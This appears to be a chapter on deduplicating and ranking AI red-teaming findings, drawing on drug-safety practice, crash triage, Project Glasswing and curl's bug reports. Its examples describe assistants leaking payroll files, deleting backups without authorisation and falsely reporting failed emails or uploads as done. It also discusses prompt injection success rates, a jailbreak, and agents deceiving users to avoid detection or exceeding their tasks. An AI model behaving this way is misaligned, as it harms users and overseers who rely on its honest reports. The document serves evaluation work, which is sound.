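A copy is a second report of the same event, such as when two judges flag the same transcript. A repeat is the same failure in a new event, such as the same false claim about an email in another run. Duplicate drug reports are copies, so assessors should count them once. The 11 email findings are repeats. A reviewer may need to read only one or two of them, but the count shows how often the failure happened.

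Good record-keeping eliminates most copies. Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, list a unique case number as one way to reduce duplication. The number should stay the same as a report passes between organisations. A laboratory can number each run when it starts and each branch when the investigator rewinds, and keep those numbers through every later step.

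Repeats are harder to find because the scene and the wording differ. A common approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Janiczak and colleagues tested this approach on the written accounts in drug reports. Across the whole sample, a similarity cut-off that caught 96% of duplicate pairs also wrongly matched 6% of non-duplicate pairs. Within a single review, where the reports concern the same drug or drug class and the same reaction, a cut-off that caught 92% of duplicate pairs wrongly matched 30% of non-duplicate pairs.

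Findings from one scenario will resemble one another whether or not they show the same failure. A program that wrongly linked 30% of pairs of distinct findings would make about 1,500 false links among 100 such findings, which form 4,950 pairs. If it then merged all findings connected by links, all 100 would probably end up in one group.

### Crashes with known causes

In fuzzing, software testers feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keep those that crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers group them. They have a better way to check their grouping than red-teamers do, because they can trace a crash to a particular bug.

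*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) groups crashes by embedding two records of each one. The first is the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, and the second is a report describing the memory error. GPTrace embeds the trace twice, with and without its finer details, then adds the embeddings together and looks for dense clusters. This doesn't require knowing the number of bugs in advance.

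The benchmark had more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, with 50 known bugs. Purity measures how far each group consists of crashes from a single bug, and inverse purity measures how far each bug's crashes are in one group. The F-measure combines the two. The scores are averages over the 14 programs.

| Method | Groups crashes by | Groups formed | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
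|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of crash records | 75 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | Identical stack traces | 1,213 | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| DeFault | Sections of code linked to crashes | 28 | 82% | 97% | 82% |
| Igor | Shape of the path through the code | 40 | 78% | 83% | 72% |

A developer who opens one crash from each group would read 75 with GPTrace and 1,213 with Crashwalk. DeFault and Igor formed fewer groups than there were bugs, so that developer would certainly miss some. (Herter and colleagues had to rebuild DeFault from its published description, so the original might do better.)

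A group with high purity can still hide a rare failure. A program that groups transcripts by wording could easily put the payroll leak in with the 11 false claims, because all 12 involve sending email. The group would have a purity of 92%, and a reviewer who opened one transcript at random would have a 92% chance of missing the leak. GPTrace also mixed different bugs together when grouping failures in the program xmllint. It formed 22 groups for eight bugs, but their purity was only 83%.

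When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that an overlooked bug will probably resurface in the next round of fuzzing, once developers have fixed the others. A laboratory about to release a model may not have another round, so it should prefer more groups, at least for findings that could be severe.

Embeddings will probably work less well on transcripts than on crashes. A stack trace is short and lists the code involved, while most of a transcript describes a scene the investigator made up. The programs in the benchmark are also well known, so the embedding model's training data may have included them.

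Grouping findings by what each test was checking takes less work. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from the written standards for email, web and other internet software, then wrote tests just inside and just outside each rule. Different programs gave different results on 1,059 of the tests. Keeping only the cases most likely to be real bugs left 218, and grouping those by rule and side of the rule left 144 to check by hand.

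A laboratory could group findings by the seed instruction that produced them. This requires no extra labeling, but the seed describes the test rather than the failure. In *CornerCase*, two different rules led to the same test, which exposed faults in how web servers handle an unusual character. One seed can also produce several unrelated failures.

### One fix, one failure

In their study of security holes and other bugs, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted defects by a "one-fix rule", under which each listed defect should correspond to one repair. Models often described the same defect in different words, and some reports covered several defects.

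The researchers therefore split each report into single claims before merging anything, and recorded which report each claim came from. A program used the file, line, title and description to find possible matches on the existing list. A separate step then assigned the claim to an existing entry or proposed a new one. Further reviews settled disputed cases, and an audit of the whole list looked for entries that should have been merged or split. The final list had 1,091 entries, of which 841 were real defects.

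Earlier checks had left 84 groups of confirmed defects among the reports that models had wrongly rejected. The audit found that most of these groups repeated defects already on the list, and only 27 were new. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching reports to known defects the hardest part of scaling up the study, even though every claim pointed to a place in the code.

Transcripts need splitting too, since an assistant can commit two failures in one transcript, such as leaking a file and then lying about it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, uses a model to write a separate record for each problem in a session. Each record includes supporting quotations, the turns they came from and a confidence rating.

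### When there is no line of code

Reviewers could count two model failures as one if both involve the same prompt trick, behaviour or remedy. These five invented findings show how much the choice matters.

| Finding | Trick | Behaviour | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Auditors" with a deadline ask for the payroll file, and the assistant sends it | Deadline | Data leak | Approval step |
| 2. A colleague needs disk space within minutes, and the assistant deletes the backups | Deadline | Unauthorised deletion | Approval step |
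| 3. The user starts a story about a disloyal clerk, and the assistant really emails the client list to a rival | Fiction | Data leak | Approval step |
| 4. The system shortens a long conversation and drops an email error, and the assistant says the email went out | None | False completion | Repair the shortening |
| 5. A report is due, and the assistant sees the upload fail but says it worked | Deadline | False completion | Train it to report errors |

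Each rule sorts the five findings into three failures, but the groups differ. Grouping by trick combines findings 1, 2 and 5. Grouping by behaviour combines 1 with 3 and 4 with 5. Grouping by remedy combines 1, 2 and 3.

Grouping findings by the trick used is useful for studying attacks, but the groups can be very broad. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the conversations from a red-teaming contest into seven families of tricks, and one family, impersonation and fiction, appeared in 51% of the conversations. In our table, a reviewer who opened only finding 5 from the deadline group would see a false claim about an upload and miss both the payroll leak and the deleted backups.

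Behaviour is easier to recognise from a transcript. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from real agent sessions, catalogues named behaviours such as repeating a failed step unchanged or reporting complete success when part of a job failed. But the same behaviour can have different causes. If developers fixed only the shortening and closed findings 4 and 5 together, the assistant would still make false claims about failed uploads.

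Grouping failures by remedy comes closest to the one-fix rule and is the most useful basis for assigning work. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups agent failures by the error and the action that would correct it. It first removes what the embeddings of all failure descriptions have in common, and uses a model judge to decide whether close pairs belong together. It then writes a description of each group and accepts it only if it fits every member and none of the most similar failures outside the group. A failure can match several descriptions or none.

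Grouping failures by remedy is less reliable for models than for code, because a fix to a model is much less specific. A single round of training can change many behaviours, so two failures that disappear together may have had little in common. The proposed remedy should be the narrowest change likely to work, and it remains a guess until somebody tries it. An approval step might stop findings 1, 2 and 3 but leave the assistant just as likely to obey an outsider in a situation the step doesn't cover.

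Reviewers waste time if the pipeline merges too few transcripts and miss findings if it merges too many. Suppose each of the five findings turns up ten times and a transcript takes 15 minutes to read. Reading all 50 takes 12.5 hours. Reading one per group takes 45 minutes under any of the three rules, but leaves two of the five findings unread. If a model labels each transcript by trick and behaviour, and the pipeline merges only those that match on both, there are five groups. Reading one transcript from each takes 75 minutes and covers all five findings, provided the labels are right. The reviewers can then combine groups by remedy when they hand the work to developers.

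Some large groups of findings will have nothing to do with the target's character. *Taxi* (2026) clusters individual steps from many agent runs, and faulty tools or set-up caused three of the four real cases in its main list. In one, nearly identical login failures across unrelated runs came from a single revoked access token. In the fourth case, an agent went beyond the target its user had specified. Checking the largest and most uniform groups for broken tools first could clear many findings with one repair.

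### Attempts, scenarios and failures

What counts as one failure can change which model looks safer. For the September 2026 system card, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to test coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The test covered 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

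| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with a check on incoming text | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Attacks succeeded almost five times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5 when counted by attempt, but the two models were close when counted by scenario. The added check cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by four fifths but did not completely protect any scenario.

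With 200 attempts per scenario, the scenario count can get close to its maximum even if few attempts succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would break into about 98% of scenarios. The attempt rate is a better guide to the danger from one attack of this kind, while the scenario count is a better guide to the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

Counting successful attacks and counting the scenarios where at least one attack succeeded can rank models in opposite orders. In a similar test on agents that operate a computer screen, five attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario, and two on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario. These numbers are too small to show which model is safer, but a table with only one of the counts would make one model look safer.

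Neither count shows how many distinct weaknesses there are. In the coding test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Every success came through its fallback model, Opus 4.8. A count by remedy might therefore begin by grouping all 38 scenarios under one entry, the fallback to Opus 4.8.

### Linking findings instead of deleting them

Once assessors have found a set of duplicates, they have to decide whether to keep the first report, the best one or a combination. Janiczak and colleagues knew of no published research on this choice. In their experience, one report in a set sometimes contains critical information that the others lack.

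A laboratory can avoid the choice by keeping every finding and linking each one to an entry for the failure it shows. *CornerCase* ranks the cases within each group but keeps them all available, and Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the link from every report to its entry. Reviewers can start with the clearest transcript and open the others when they need to know whether the failure also happens without a deadline or in another language.

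The entry should give the number of runs, scenarios and investigators behind it, with copies counted once. Eleven false claims are good evidence of a general habit if they come from nine scenarios and two investigators, but they may reflect a single odd conversation if they all come from one session that the investigator kept rewinding. The entry should also give the total number of runs tested, so that reviewers can work out a rate.

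Links are also easy to undo. When developers have a fix for the email failure, they can rerun all 11 linked cases. If two still fail, those two get their own entry, and reviewers know to read their transcripts next.

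## Severity ranking and how far machine ratings can be trusted

Once a pipeline has linked the duplicates, reviewers need to know which of the distinct failures are worst. A model usually rates severity first because it has already read the transcripts, so people may never see a failure that it underrates.

### Serious events and severe ones

In drug safety, "severe" describes how intense an event is, and "serious" describes its outcome. A severe headache is usually not serious, but a mild heart attack is. Under internationally agreed criteria, an event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or is a birth defect. Other medically important events can also count.

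Severity in red-teaming depends on consequences, so it is closer to what drug assessors call seriousness than to what they call severity, which means intensity. A judge that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 can easily score intensity instead of consequences. It may rate twenty messages of gushing praise, which do little harm, above a payroll leak that takes one polite line.

Drug assessors call an event life-threatening only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time, not if a worse version of the event could have killed them. Red-teamers can't apply this rule literally, because most of their events happen in invented scenarios where nobody can be hurt. They have to judge what would have followed if the scenario had been real, and two careful raters may disagree about how far to follow the consequences. For example, Anthropic rated the compiler incident as low severity partly because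 it did no harm. But the same weakness could in theory have let Fable 5.1 run arbitrary code, and a rater who scored that possibility would have chosen a higher level.

A serious outcome is also no evidence that the suspected cause produced it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that there is no obvious link between how serious an event is and how likely the medicine is to have caused it. It recommends assessing serious events early because they would matter more if the medicine did turn out to be the cause. A laboratory should likewise use severity to decide how soon people read a finding, but not to judge how likely the finding is to be real.

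### Events that need no minimum count

Ranking by count puts rare events low on the list, even the most serious ones. The World Health Organization's definition of a signal, which CIOMS quotes, allows for this by making the number of reports needed depend on how serious the event is and how good the reports are. The EMA also keeps a list of designated medical events that assessors review regardless of the statistics, such as aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells.

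The list had only 62 terms in January 2023, while a broader list of important medical events had more than 7,500. Medicines often cause the listed conditions, so even one report has a fair chance of being right. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page calls the list a "safety net" and says it leaves out conditions common in the general population, which would bring in many unrelated cases.

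*Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) compared the list with other ways of choosing drug-event pairs for review. It counted a flag as correct if the reaction was already in the drug's official product information.

| Rule for flagging a pair | Known reactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Designated medical event | 19.1% | 15.4% |
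| Designated medical event, no alarm from the odds ratio | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| Important medical event with a reported death | 40.9% | 5.4% |
| Important medical event with a reported death, no alarm from the odds ratio | 11.9% | 2.3% |

The list was almost as precise for pairs that the odds ratio had not flagged, so it finds reactions that counting misses. Flagging deaths worked much worse. Of the pairs it flagged that the odds ratio had not, only about one in 43 was a known reaction, presumably because many patients die of the illness they were taking the drug for. A laboratory should therefore list specific failures, such as "sent private data outside the company", rather than flag every transcript that mentions something terrible.

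Listing designated events doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them sooner. Among several thousand published drug signals, those about designated events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events, and took just as long to reach the public. Assessors may have seen fewer reports than the global database held, but 15 is still many more than a single report.

### Severity scales for AI failures

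A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed severity scale. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off all public access. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow.

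When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find it

The total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic did not find a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak would be easy to discover and use, work on many tasks, and greatly increase what attackers can do.

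Raters could differ most on the first item, because it depends on which other tools exist. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way makes sense for help given to attackers, but a model that leaks a payroll file does the same damage however many other models would leak it.

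Adding up the scores can also hide a serious weakness, as it can on the Naranjo scale. A jailbreak that scores 4 for new capability and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each of the four criteria. Anthropic's rule that raters can raise the level is meant for such cases, but it only works if someone notices them.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) covers 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) separately from deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then places each incident within its tier.

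Two raters could disagree about what the agent knew, especially when the public record is only a few sentences long. The scale also measures intent rather than harm, so an agent that carelessly destroyed a customer database wouldn't qualify. Because 21 of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, a Claude model is grading many incidents that involve other Claude models.

OpenAI assigns severity levels to alerts about its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that in five months and tens of millions of sessions, no real conversation reached the highest level and about 1,000 reached a moderate one, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. The empty top level is reassuring, but it gives raters few real examples to learn where that level begins.

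Bug bounties usually pay by severity tier, so the person reporting a flaw has a reason to argue for a higher rating and the company has a reason to argue for a lower one. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Raters answer separate questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login and how much private data the flaw exposes, and a formula combines the answers. Raters may disagree about what a typical installation looks like.

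CVSS is harder to apply to models because it assumes an attacker, and an assistant can delete the backups without one. It also has no obvious way to score a failure that happens in 28% of runs. OWASP, a software security foundation, has drafted an adaptation called AIVSS that accounts for features such as how independently an agent acts.

### Claude's ratings and those of security experts

Published agreement studies of these AI scales are hard to find, so the best evidence on machine severity ratings comes from software security. Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source programs for security flaws and paid outside firms to check the results. By May 2026, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) at that level, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Another 493 were real but less severe, about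 three times as many as the 165 false alarms.

A later comparison looks much better. The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2 compares Claude's first rating with the security firm's for 1,868 flaws:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
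| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.78. Of the 1,430 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. Claude's critical ratings were less reliable, since the firms agreed with only 170 of 302.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a much wider gap in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells tools for prioritising software flaws, and compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, the people who look after each program. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even if Claude recognised every flaw the maintainers considered high or critical, they agreed with at most 56% of its high and critical ratings.

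### How selection changes the comparison

The improvement between May and November mostly reflects which flaws are in the table. The table contains only 57 flaws that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated lower, yet people had already downgraded 493 by May. Revised ratings and withdrawn duplicates may explain some of the difference, but probably not all 436 cases. Anthropic prioritizes reporting flaws that are still high or critical after human review, so many of the downgraded ones have probably not reached the ledger. A laboratory therefore can't use the 88% agreement rate to estimate how often experts would accept a new rating from Claude.

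Reporting only the flaws that a model rates as high can also exaggerate how much it overrates severity. Suppose a model and a maintainer each rate 300 of 1,000 flaws as high, and 200 flaws are rated high by both. If the laboratory reports only the model's 300, the maintainer will rate 67% of them as high, so the model will seem to overrate severity even though it rates as many flaws high as the maintainer does. If the laboratory started from the maintainer's 300 instead, the model would seem to underrate severity by the same amount.

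Garrity's comparison probably has this problem. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws in it high or critical, but by May it had given that rating to only 27% of everything it had found, so the flaws with maintainer ratings were clearly not typical. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory. If maintainers publish advisories mainly for their worse flaws, that would make the gap look smaller.

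Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the November table, firms rated a flaw lower than Claude 169 times and higher only 56 times, even though Anthropic favours flaws that firms rate highly. To measure the bias properly, people would have to rate a random sample of flaws from all four of Claude's bands without seeing its ratings, because seeing them may shift their own ratings closer to Claude's.

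It's also unclear whether maintainers' ratings are the right standard. Maintainers know whether anyone can reach the faulty code and what the program is supposed to protect against, which Claude often doesn't. But each project has its own rules, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. Many maintainers are also overloaded, and a high rating means urgent work for them. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

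The people who trained a model know it best, but giving one of its failures a high severity rating may delay their release. A laboratory could ask them for the facts and have someone outside the team set the final severity level.

### How overrating destroys a ranking

Overrating pushes failures of very different severity into the top band of the scale, where their ratings no longer distinguish them. If the scale had no top band, a model that rated every failure exactly ten times too high would leave their order unchanged.

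Suppose an audit produces 20 findings, of which two are grave, six are moderate and 12 are minor. One of those counted as minor is a false alarm. Reviewers have time for five findings. They start with the highest severity band and choose at random within each band.

| Ratings | Findings in the top band | Chance of reading both grave findings | Chance of reading neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 100% | 0% |
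| One band too high | 8 | 36% | 11% |
| All in the top band | 20 | 5% | 55% |

In every row, 95% of the findings are real, so a laboratory that measured only how many findings were real would see no difference between the rows. When every finding is rated in the top band, reviewers are more likely than not to miss both grave findings.

The priority formula would make this worse, because when severity is equal it ranks findings higher if they are quick to read and likely to be real. In the earlier example with four findings and an hour of reviewer time, the praise for a bad business plan would come first and the payroll leak last. After the first three transcripts, the reviewer would have 30 minutes left for the payroll leak transcript, which takes 40 minutes to read.

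### Getting a more reliable order

Recording the parts of a rating lets reviewers find out why two raters disagree. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) complained that Anthropic publishes severity levels without the CVSS metric values behind them, so outsiders can't see what makes Claude's ratings too high. For an AI failure, the parts could be the worst likely outcome, the number of people affected, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how soon someone would notice. The chance that the finding is real should stay out of the severity rating, because the priority formula already includes it.

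The model should also list the steps that lead to harm, and for each step either quote a line from the log or mark the step as an assumption. For the deleted backups, the steps are that the assistant deleted the folder, no other copy existed, and the company could not restore its files. The second step is an assumption that someone can check in a minute, and the severity drops if another copy existed. Such checks supply some of the local knowledge that Claude lacks when it rates software. Models can write convincing stories about harm, so reviewers should check the assumptions before accepting a high rating.

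If too many findings share the top band, the laboratory can ask a model which of two is worse and repeat this until it has an order. Comparing every pair among 50 findings would take 1,225 comparisons, but a standard sorting method needs fewer than 300. The laboratory should show the model some pairs in both orders, in case it tends to pick whichever finding comes first. The final order doesn't show whether the first finding is twice or a hundred times as bad as the second. Including a few old findings that people have already rated gives the list some reference points.

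Recalibration uses human ratings to work out what a machine rating is worth. Suppose a laboratory values the four bands at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Using the firms' ratings in the November table, the average value of each of Claude's bands is:

| Claude's rating | Nominal value | Average value by the firms' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,000 | 600 |
| High | 100 | 108 |
| Medium | 10 | 22 |
| Low | 1 | 90 |

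The last row is weak evidence for reading low-rated findings before medium ones, because it depends on three critical flaws among only 34, and some low-rated flaws may be on the ledger because a firm saw that they were worse than rated. Recalibration needs a random sample from every band. Reviewing thirty findings from each of four bands would take about 30 hours at fifteen minutes each, and the laboratory would need to check the result again after changing the judge. Recalibration also can't separate findings that share a band, so if the model rates everything critical, every finding gets the same corrected value.

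A laboratory therefore also needs its own version of the designated events list. It could include sending private data outside the organisation, destroying data that nobody can restore, disabling monitoring, faking a person's approval and acting on real systems from inside a test. The model or a simple program only has to recognise the type of failure, and any match goes to a person whatever its severity score. If 1% of 4,100 runs matched the list, spending five minutes on each would take about three and a half hours.

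Common behaviours don't belong on the list of designated events, however bad they sound. Anthropic's models tried guessing passwords in every login test, so listing that behaviour could fill the queue with transcripts of the same thing. The European guideline recommends reviewing the list periodically in light of experience. A laboratory could do this after each release, adding any type of failure that human reviewers had to move up to the top band.

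## Records from organisations that have processed large volumes of AI findings

Software security has the fullest records of what happens when AI produces more findings than reviewers can check. Scanning for flaws there now costs far less than checking the results. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, checking them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

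### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of Project Glasswing, which it began in April 2026 to search for security flaws with Claude. Outside firms check Claude's findings and write the reports for maintainers. Some findings go straight to maintainers instead, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them unchecked. Most of the May counts below appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November counts come from Anthropic's dashboard.

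| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without the firms' check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Claude added about 15,000 candidates and the firms reviewed about 4,500. The number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At that rate of review, the firms would need more than three years to finish them, even if Claude found nothing new.

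Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step, but the November counts suggest that the next step, reporting confirmed findings to maintainers, is also a bottleneck. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the others are duplicates, but Anthropic also says that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. More reviewers might therefore have mainly added to the backlog of confirmed findings waiting to be reported.

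Fixes come faster when the finder owns the code. By May, companies scanning their own software with Anthropic's product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 97 of the flaws Glasswing reported. An AI laboratory's position is closer to that of the companies, because it trains the model it tests.

In September, Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic had found 26,153 candidates by then, and 2,736 of them were on the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had reported another 2,096 that had no confirmed fix. It had withdrawn 245, marked two as duplicates, and had yet to send 191. The dashboard at that time showed 421 fixes, more than twice the ledger's figure, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. At least 18 of the flaws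 already had a fix before Anthropic reported them, which is one drawback of a long queue.

The count of two duplicates was far too low. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had presumably checked the same flaw twice because Anthropic had reported it twice.

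### The argument over the 91% figure

The 91% applies only to the 1,900 findings that somebody chose to review. Echo, a software supply chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, pointed out that these were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic's counts support this, since Claude had rated most of the reviewed flaws high or critical but most of the candidates lower. If half of the other 21,119 candidates were real, the rate for the whole set would be 53%.

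The rate has since risen to about 96% of the 4,476 findings that the firms reviewed between May and November. It should have fallen if the firms had started with the most convincing candidates and worked downwards, so the rise is mild evidence that the unreviewed findings aren't much worse. But newer models may have produced better candidates, and Anthropic still gives priority to flaws with high ratings. Reviewing 300 random candidates would give the overall rate to within about six percentage points.

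Garrity doubts the rate partly because the September ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the details creates a new entry, and flaws are often fixed long after they are reported.

Garrity's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a security firm can confirm a flaw that the program's better-informed maintainers would reject. Anthropic counts such findings as real, along with ones that someone else had already reported. It recommends treating the rate as "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of fixes more reliable, though slow to arrive. A laboratory that reports the precision of its own findings should say who judged them and whether already known failures count.

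### curl's reports got better and harder to handle

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about the security reports it receives. In 2025, many were what Stenberg calls AI slop, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could simply open new accounts. curl ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026.

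By spring, the worthless reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. The figures below come from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *Tag Archives* posts, and from a weekly update, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

| Period | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 20% AI slop, 5% genuine vulnerabilities |
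| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% genuine vulnerabilities, and more ordinary bugs than before |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | 12 confirmed vulnerabilities with half the release cycle left |
| A week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting release |

The share of reports that were genuine vulnerabilities tripled, so the team had to read six or seven reports to find one, compared with about 20 before. But because reports now arrived at a rate of one a day, the number that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from about two a week to six. These also took longer to settle. In the October talk, Stenberg said each issue took hours to days of work, with better reports taking longer. This is presumably because a made-up function is quicker to rule out than a real bug with uncertain consequences.

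The talk describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. In May, for example, a scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team decided that three were behaviour already covered in the documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Five findings in an unusually well-tested program can't establish a general error rate, but most of the rejected findings came from misjudging what curl is meant to do.

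An empty list from a tool is also weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's security tool had no further findings on curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, the security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became confirmed vulnerabilities. Fort was promoting AISLE's product, but Stenberg had publicly posted both the empty results and the count of 29.

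Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring AI reports would mean ignoring real flaws, because the reports are now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". A developer at the GNOME desktop project makes a similar case in *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (GNOME, 2026), but also advises maintainers to close bad reports quickly and sometimes without a reply.

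curl chose to split its queue by severity. Since October 26, it has handled reports of low or medium severity in public and kept only the worse ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be placed below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Outsiders can now help assess the minor ones, and anyone can see what others have already reported. A laboratory could open its low-severity findings to the whole company in the same way, and keep its few safety specialists for the rest.

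Ten days after the change, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The service rated one vulnerability medium and the other 44 low, so the ratings were little help in deciding where to start. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many with a suggested patch (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Even at two hours each, the 45 would take one person more than two working weeks.

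The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026)). The team that handles vulnerability records for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all work except watching for emergencies from September 17 to October 6. There were none, according to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*. Three weeks without an emergency don't prove that such a break is safe. A laboratory can pause its investigators, which is better than pausing its reviewers.

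### Long, persuasive reports at QEMU

QEMU is a free program that imitates one computer on another. Its developers began receiving more bug reports in about March 2026, and one account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) explains that as the reports became more plausible, the developers had to debate how much effort to spend on doubtful ones, for fear of missing a genuine problem.

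One report was nearly 4,000 words long and included a program written to trigger the fault. After some time with it, a reader could work out the claim that the receiving copy of QEMU may shut down if somebody tampers with the data sent when a running virtual machine moves to another computer. Bennée found the text persuasive but still couldn't tell whether the fault was critical, and thought an expert would probably have to decide.

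A red-teaming judge can cause the same problem by writing a long justification for its score. The investigator or judge should therefore state the claim in two or three sentences and cite the log lines that support it. Reviewers can read the longer explanation after looking at those lines, when it is less likely to sway them.

QEMU's developers have tried using language models to send each report to the right person, but this helps only if there is such a person. Nearly half of the confidential issues still open are in code that few people maintain. Someone has triaged them, but probably nobody will work on them. A laboratory could have the same problem with failures in a rarely used language or an old tool, so it should check that every category of finding has an owner before it generates more findings.

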